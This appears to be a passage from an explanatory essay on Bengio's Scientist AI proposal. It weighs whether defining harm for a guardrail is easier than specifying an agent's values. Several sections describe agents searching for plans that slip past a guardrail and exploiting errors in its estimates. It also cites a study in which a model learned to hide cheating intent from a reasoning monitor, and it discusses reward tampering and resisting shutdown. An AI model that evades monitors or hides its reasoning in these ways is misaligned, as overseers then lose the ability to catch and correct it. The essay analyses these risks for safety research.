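That uncertainty may restrain a would-be dictator, who has reason to fear that a powerful agent would turn on him too. A Predictor with no hidden goals would remove that fear, and so would an agent that reliably obeyed him.

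## Whether the remaining choices are easier than specifying values for an agent

People who build a Scientist AI still have to choose a prior, a definition of harm, a risk limit and a group of users. The strong relocation claim is that these choices are as hard as specifying values for an agent. Four questions help test this claim: how much people have to specify, how precisely, whether anything searches for gaps in what they wrote, and whether they can correct mistakes. The search for gaps matters most, because a rough definition can work for years if nothing exploits its flaws.

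### Why a rough definition of harm may be enough

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues accepted that one of the remaining choices, how to define the harmful event H, could be as hard as the original problem. They wrote that a definition that could withstand optimization pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem", the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want. But they argued that H doesn't have to be that good, because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. H also affects which questions count as safety questions in training, but not the posterior that training pushes the Predictor towards.

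Optimization pressure comes from searching through many options for the one that scores best on some measure, and it causes measures to fail under Goodhart's law. Bengio and colleagues (2025) told an apocryphal story about a factory that had a quota for the number of nails and made vast numbers of tiny, useless ones.

A system that only answers questions puts little pressure of this kind on H. Suppose the health ministry defines H as "deadly diseases become more common", as carelessly as it defined its agent's goal. An agent trying to prevent H might lock everyone in permanent isolation. A guardrail with the same definition would make a much smaller mistake. If an official asked whether permanent isolation would end an epidemic, the guardrail would release the answer, because isolation makes disease rarer. The official would learn that it probably would, and could still choose vaccination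 instead. The system did not search thousands of answers for a terrible one that the rules allowed, and training never rewarded the Predictor for getting answers past the guardrail.

H can also be much shorter than a list of forbidden acts, because it describes an outcome, such as a plague that kills a million people. The Predictor estimates which answers would lead to that outcome, so the designers don't have to think of every way to start a plague. An agent's designers could tell it to avoid the same outcome, but they would also have to say what it should pursue and how to weigh that against everything else its actions might affect.

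People can still search for gaps in the guardrail. If it refuses a poisoner's question, he can reword the question 500 times, and the 2026 safety argument does not cover hostile questions. But he has to find the gap himself, and the operators can close his account. Most users are not trying to get around the guardrail, so a rough definition may well be enough for them.

### When the guardrail screens an agent

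When Scientist AI checks an AI agent's proposed actions, the pressure on H returns, because the agent searches for actions that serve its goal.

A drug company might give its sales agent the goal of maximizing profit, with a guardrail whose designers define H as "someone dies from taking the company's drug". The agent's most profitable plan, worth $9 million, is to recommend double doses, and the guardrail blocks it because the overdoses would kill some patients. The next plan, worth $7 million, is to persuade patients to give up a rival medicine that works better. Some of them will die of their disease, but nobody will die from taking the company's drug, so the guardrail allows it. Honest advertising would have earned $2 million. The agent arrived at the second plan by proposing plans in order of profit until one passed, which didn't require it to want anyone dead or to know how the designers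 had defined H.

If the designers expand H to include deaths from giving up other medicines, the agent will move on to its next plan. The designers are then in the same position as the ministry, which ruled out mass death and got mass isolation instead. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues expected the same problem inside a single agent, which could look for loopholes in its safety goal if that goal conflicted with its main one. Moving the safety goal into a separate guardrail stops the agent from reinterpreting it, but the two goals still conflict.

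They also accepted that no safety specification can be complete, and pointed out that aviation regulators don't demand certainty either, only that the chance of catastrophic failure stay below one in a billion per flight hour. But an agent that tries thousands of plans is likely to find whatever its guardrail overlooks, whereas a crack in a wing is no more likely to start in a part because the inspectors forgot it.

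Even if H were perfect, an agent could exploit errors in the Predictor's estimates. The 2026 argument that dangerous Predictors are rare assumes that serious harm takes many coordinated errors, such as the 10,000 misjudged turns in the mental-health example. Suppose a guardrail wrongly passes 1 in 100 harmful replies, its errors are independent, and a chatbot can submit 2,000 different harmful replies at each turn. The chance that at least one reply gets through at every one of the 10,000 turns is above 99.99%. The chatbot picks out the errors it needs, so the errors don't have to be coordinated. Bengio and colleagues exclude such uncoordinated errors from their safety argument.

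The scaffold could stop the chatbot after three refusals in a turn, which would again make it practically impossible to succeed at every turn. But a capable chatbot might predict which replies would pass and submit only those.

Developers could accidentally train an agent to fool its guardrail. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that Scientist AI could evaluate an agent during training and flag dangerous cases. If developers then rewarded the agent whenever its proposals passed, training would favour both safe proposals and unsafe ones that fool the guardrail. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found a similar effect in 2025. They penalized a model when a monitor spotted an intention to cheat in its written reasoning, and the model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating.

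### Whether a more cautious or more capable guardrail would help

The guardrail could block any action that causes harm on at least one plausible reading of H. The agent then has to find a plan that looks harmless on all of them. If each of five readings misses a tenth of harmful plans, and the misses are independent, only 1 harmful plan in 100,000 gets past all five. But if none of the readings covers deaths from giving up a rival medicine, all five will miss a plan that causes such deaths.

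Bengio and colleagues also proposed that the guardrail reject questions with contradictory or very unlikely assumptions. The probability of harm in circumstances X is

P(H | X) = P(H and X) / P(X)

If X is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, so any answer satisfies the training objective. If X is very unlikely, a tiny error can change the answer greatly. Suppose X has a probability of 1 in a billion, and the probability of X and harm together is 0.9 in a billion. The correct answer is 90%, but a network that estimated the second figure as 0.1 in a billion would return 10%. An agent could exploit such errors by describing its plan as taking place in bizarre circumstances, so it makes sense to reject questions where X is impossible or very unlikely. But this would not stop the drug company's agent, because persuading patients to change medicines is not unusual.

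Bengio told the Guardian in 2025 that a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. A more capable Predictor would make fewer errors for an agent to exploit. It might detect a poisoning that a weaker one would miss, such as one the agent hid in a complicated supply contract. But the drug company's Predictor could already have forecast that patients who gave up the rival medicine would die. The guardrail didn't check for those deaths because H didn't include them.

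With a capable Predictor, the designers could define H as "the agent does something that we would have called harmful if we had understood it beforehand". The Predictor could then estimate how they would have judged the plan to discredit the rival medicine, and the guardrail would probably block it. This definition has fewer gaps because nobody has to think of each harm in advance. The designers would still have to decide whose judgement counts, and people's judgement of a plan can depend on who explains it to them.

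An agent's designers could use the same idea by telling it to do only what they would approve of if they understood it. But the agent would then be judging its own plans, and it would benefit from concluding that the designers would approve. A Predictor that works as intended gains nothing from either conclusion, which is an advantage of keeping it separate.

Bengio and colleagues leave open whether a guardrail could guarantee the safety of a powerful agent, especially one that hides its goals, and they call for more research on the question. They suspect that stronger guarantees would require limits on how developers build the agent, and they suggest starting with a Scientist AI and turning it into an agent. Such an agent might have no hidden goals, but they acknowledge that its search for plans could still lead to unsafe loopholes if the goal is hard to achieve within the safety rules.

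A narrow definition of H is harder for an agent to get around. If H covers only the deaths of at least 100,000 people, an agent will struggle to find a plan that kills that many without counting as harm. The agent could still look for plans whose danger the Predictor underestimates. It could also carry out the $7 million plan, as long as fewer than 100,000 patients died.

### Whether goal-free AI needs strictly less

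Even if defining H is hard, an agent's designers seem to face the same task and more. They must choose a prior and data from which the agent forms beliefs about the world, limit the harm it may do, and decide whom it works for. They must also give it a goal. If every choice in a goal-free design has a counterpart in an agent, goal-free AI should be no harder to specify than an agent.

This subset argument is right that specifying H and the risk limit takes less information than specifying a complete set of values. If designers could write down how good every possible outcome is, they could decide which answers to release by comparing the average result of each answer with that of silence. But they couldn't work out a complete set of values from H and the risk limit. Designers who know that "at least 10 people die of poisoning" counts as harm still don't know whether a town should build a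 hospital or a school.

But having fewer choices helps little if the hardest one remains. If H has to withstand an agent's search, defining it could account for most of the difficulty.

With goal-free AI, a town council still has to choose between a hospital and a school, but nobody has to specify in advance how every town should choose, in terms a machine can follow. This saves a great deal of work, because the council can compare two proposals without a general theory of what makes a town good.

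### Agents that leave values to people

Developers of some agents would not have to rank hospitals and schools either. They can build an agent to follow instructions instead of giving it values of its own, and they can try to make it corrigible, which means that it lets people correct it or switch it off. They would still have to specify whose instructions count, which ones the agent should refuse and what counts as a correction. That is about as much as the designers of Scientist AI have to specify, so the subset argument gives goal-free AI little advantage over this kind of agent.

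However, an instruction is a specification too, and the agent will search for ways to carry it out. The ministry's agent was following an instruction when it considered ending all life. Requiring the agent to ask permission before doing anything drastic would make it safer, but someone would have to define "drastic", and the agent's search could then favour plans that fell just short of the definition.

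Training may also fail to produce the obedience developers want. Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to training a bear cub with fish. The cub does tricks for its trainer, but as a grown grizzly it may realize it can simply take the fish. Similarly, an agent rewarded for following instructions might discover that it could get more reward by taking over the computer that records its rewards. It would then have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

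Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2016 how uncertainty could give an agent a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of costing her 10. Going ahead is worth an average of

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the owner knows whether the plan is good and switches the robot off when it isn't, leaving the decision to her is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6, so the robot does better by deferring to her. But if she decided wrongly more than 40% of the time, it would do better by ignoring her. A robot 95% sure of its plan would do better by ignoring an owner who was wrong only 10% of the time. The Predictor has no plan of its own, so nobody has to give it a reason to accept being switched off.

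The table compares four systems, assuming that the Predictor works as its designers intend.

| | Scientist AI that answers questions | Agent behind a Scientist AI guardrail | Agent that follows instructions | Agent with its own values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people specify | Prior, harm, risk limit, who may ask | The same, plus the agent's task | Whose instructions count, what to refuse | How good every outcome is |
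| How exactly | Roughly | Well enough to survive the agent's search | Well enough that no reading of an instruction is disastrous | Almost perfectly |
| What searches for gaps | Hostile users | The agent | The agent | The agent |
| How people correct mistakes | Edit the scaffold | Edit the scaffold, before the agent does lasting harm | Tell the agent, if it accepts correction | Retrain the agent, if it doesn't resist |

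### Noticing and correcting mistakes

Scientist AI's strongest advantage in the last row is that the scaffold's rules are explicit and easy to find. If a hospital finds that its definition of harm omits addiction, a programmer can add it the same afternoon. Developers of an agent with the same omission might have to retrain it and then check whether the retraining worked.

Researchers could also test the part of the safety argument that says dangerous networks are rare. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many networks and looking for dangerous ones among those with similar training loss. Finding many would refute the claim. But if researchers tested 3,000 randomly chosen networks and found no dangerous ones, they could be 95% confident only that the share was below about 1 in 1,000, a limit far higher than the share in the mental-health illustration.

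An answer that nobody fully understands is harder to check. Suppose the Predictor gives a new vaccine a 98% chance of being safe, and the Explainer supports this with 10,000 intermediate statements. At a minute each, one person would need about four working weeks to read them, and she might not be able to judge most of them.

Bengio and colleagues want users to be able to ask for more detail about any step of an explanation. But they expect some predictions to be roughly correct without being easy to interpret, like a physicist's quick guess about how water will flow. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues added that a network might contain knowledge that it can't express in the Explainer's statements. They argue that dangerous uses of such knowledge would usually show up as errors that training penalizes, but do not claim to have ruled such uses out.

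Users may also stop checking the AI's answers. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct, but about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. All of them could check the suggestion against the image, whereas a minister reading a probability about a vaccine would have much less to check it against.

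Operators could track the Predictor's accuracy on questions they can check later. If about 90% of the vaccines it rated 90% likely to be safe turned out to be safe, users would have some reason to trust its next such rating. But a good record of predicting side effects within a year is weaker evidence that it can predict side effects after 40 years. And if people investigate only the answers that surprise them, they will miss errors that agree with what they already thought.

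People can rely too much on agents too, and an agent can act before anyone has read its reasons. A person usually takes days or weeks to act on an answer, so the operators have time to withdraw it. But a hospital can correct its definition of harm only if somebody notices the mistake. If the hospital has dismissed the doctors who used to make these judgements, as the town with the old dam dismissed its engineer, being able to edit the scaffold may not help much.

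### What happens if Scientist AI succeeds

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a successful Scientist AI would run into the same kind of alignment failures as an agent. If someone asked it how to cure cancer, it might describe steps that included building an AI agent to find the cure. Anyone who followed the advice would then have to specify that agent's goal.

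This objection is right about a system that produces plans. Suppose a scaffold generates 1,000 ways to cure cancer and ranks them by the Predictor's estimate of success. If "build a powerful agent" has a 60% chance and the best drug programme has 20%, the agent will come first, even though no part of the system has the goal of building one. The scaffold has searched for whatever scores best on "cures cancer", just as the ministry's agent searched for whatever reduced disease. But the Predictor only gives a probability for each statement submitted to it. A person still has to decide whether to build the agent, and she can also ask the Predictor how likely the agent is to escape human control.

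The essay's second objection is that Scientist AI would be bad at science because it could not act on the world. For example, if coffee drinkers live longer, coffee may be good for them, or healthy people may drink more of it. Researchers can't tell which is true from more records of the same kind unless they make assumptions about causes, but they could find out by randomly assigning people to drink coffee. A commenter replied that some helpful assumptions are easy to find, for instance that causes usually come before effects and that people are usually right when they talk about causes. The essay's author answered that a system relying on what people had written would be indexing their knowledge rather than doing science.

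The records would include the results of experiments that people have already done, so the Predictor could learn from actions without taking any. Scientist AI could also propose new experiments. In the 2025 plan of Bengio and colleagues, people would carry out the most informative ones and add the results to the data. This would probably be slower than letting an AI run its own laboratory, but the system would not be limited to what people already know.

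When Bengio and colleagues posted a summary of the 2025 paper on LessWrong, another commenter liked the direction but saw no "fundamental advantages" in it. The commenter argued that the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems, because a program that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a player, unchanged, if people treat its outputs as moves.

Someone who replied argued that the difference is one of degree. On this view, training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent if it rewards outcomes in the world, measures them over long periods and gives the system rapid feedback. A system that takes many actions a second for years to raise a company's share price would be at the dangerous end, and one whose outputs developers score directly would be at the safe end.

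This is a good reason to expect fewer hidden goals in the Predictor, but it does not make the chess player safer from flaws in its ratings. If the program overrates sacrificing a queen, a player that always makes the top-rated move will keep sacrificing its queen, while someone who only consults the program will see a few bad suggestions.

How often people would use Scientist AI in this way depends partly on competition. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that Bengio's team will stay behind laboratories that let their AI explore. If that is right, companies will have a strong reason to connect the Predictor to agents. LawZero already plans to build some agents itself. The essay also praises LawZero's short-term plan to fine-tune an existing model to predict what might go wrong with a request. That guardrail could be useful long before a full Scientist AI exists, but if it screens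 agents, its definition of harm will have to hold up from the start against their search for actions that pass the screen.
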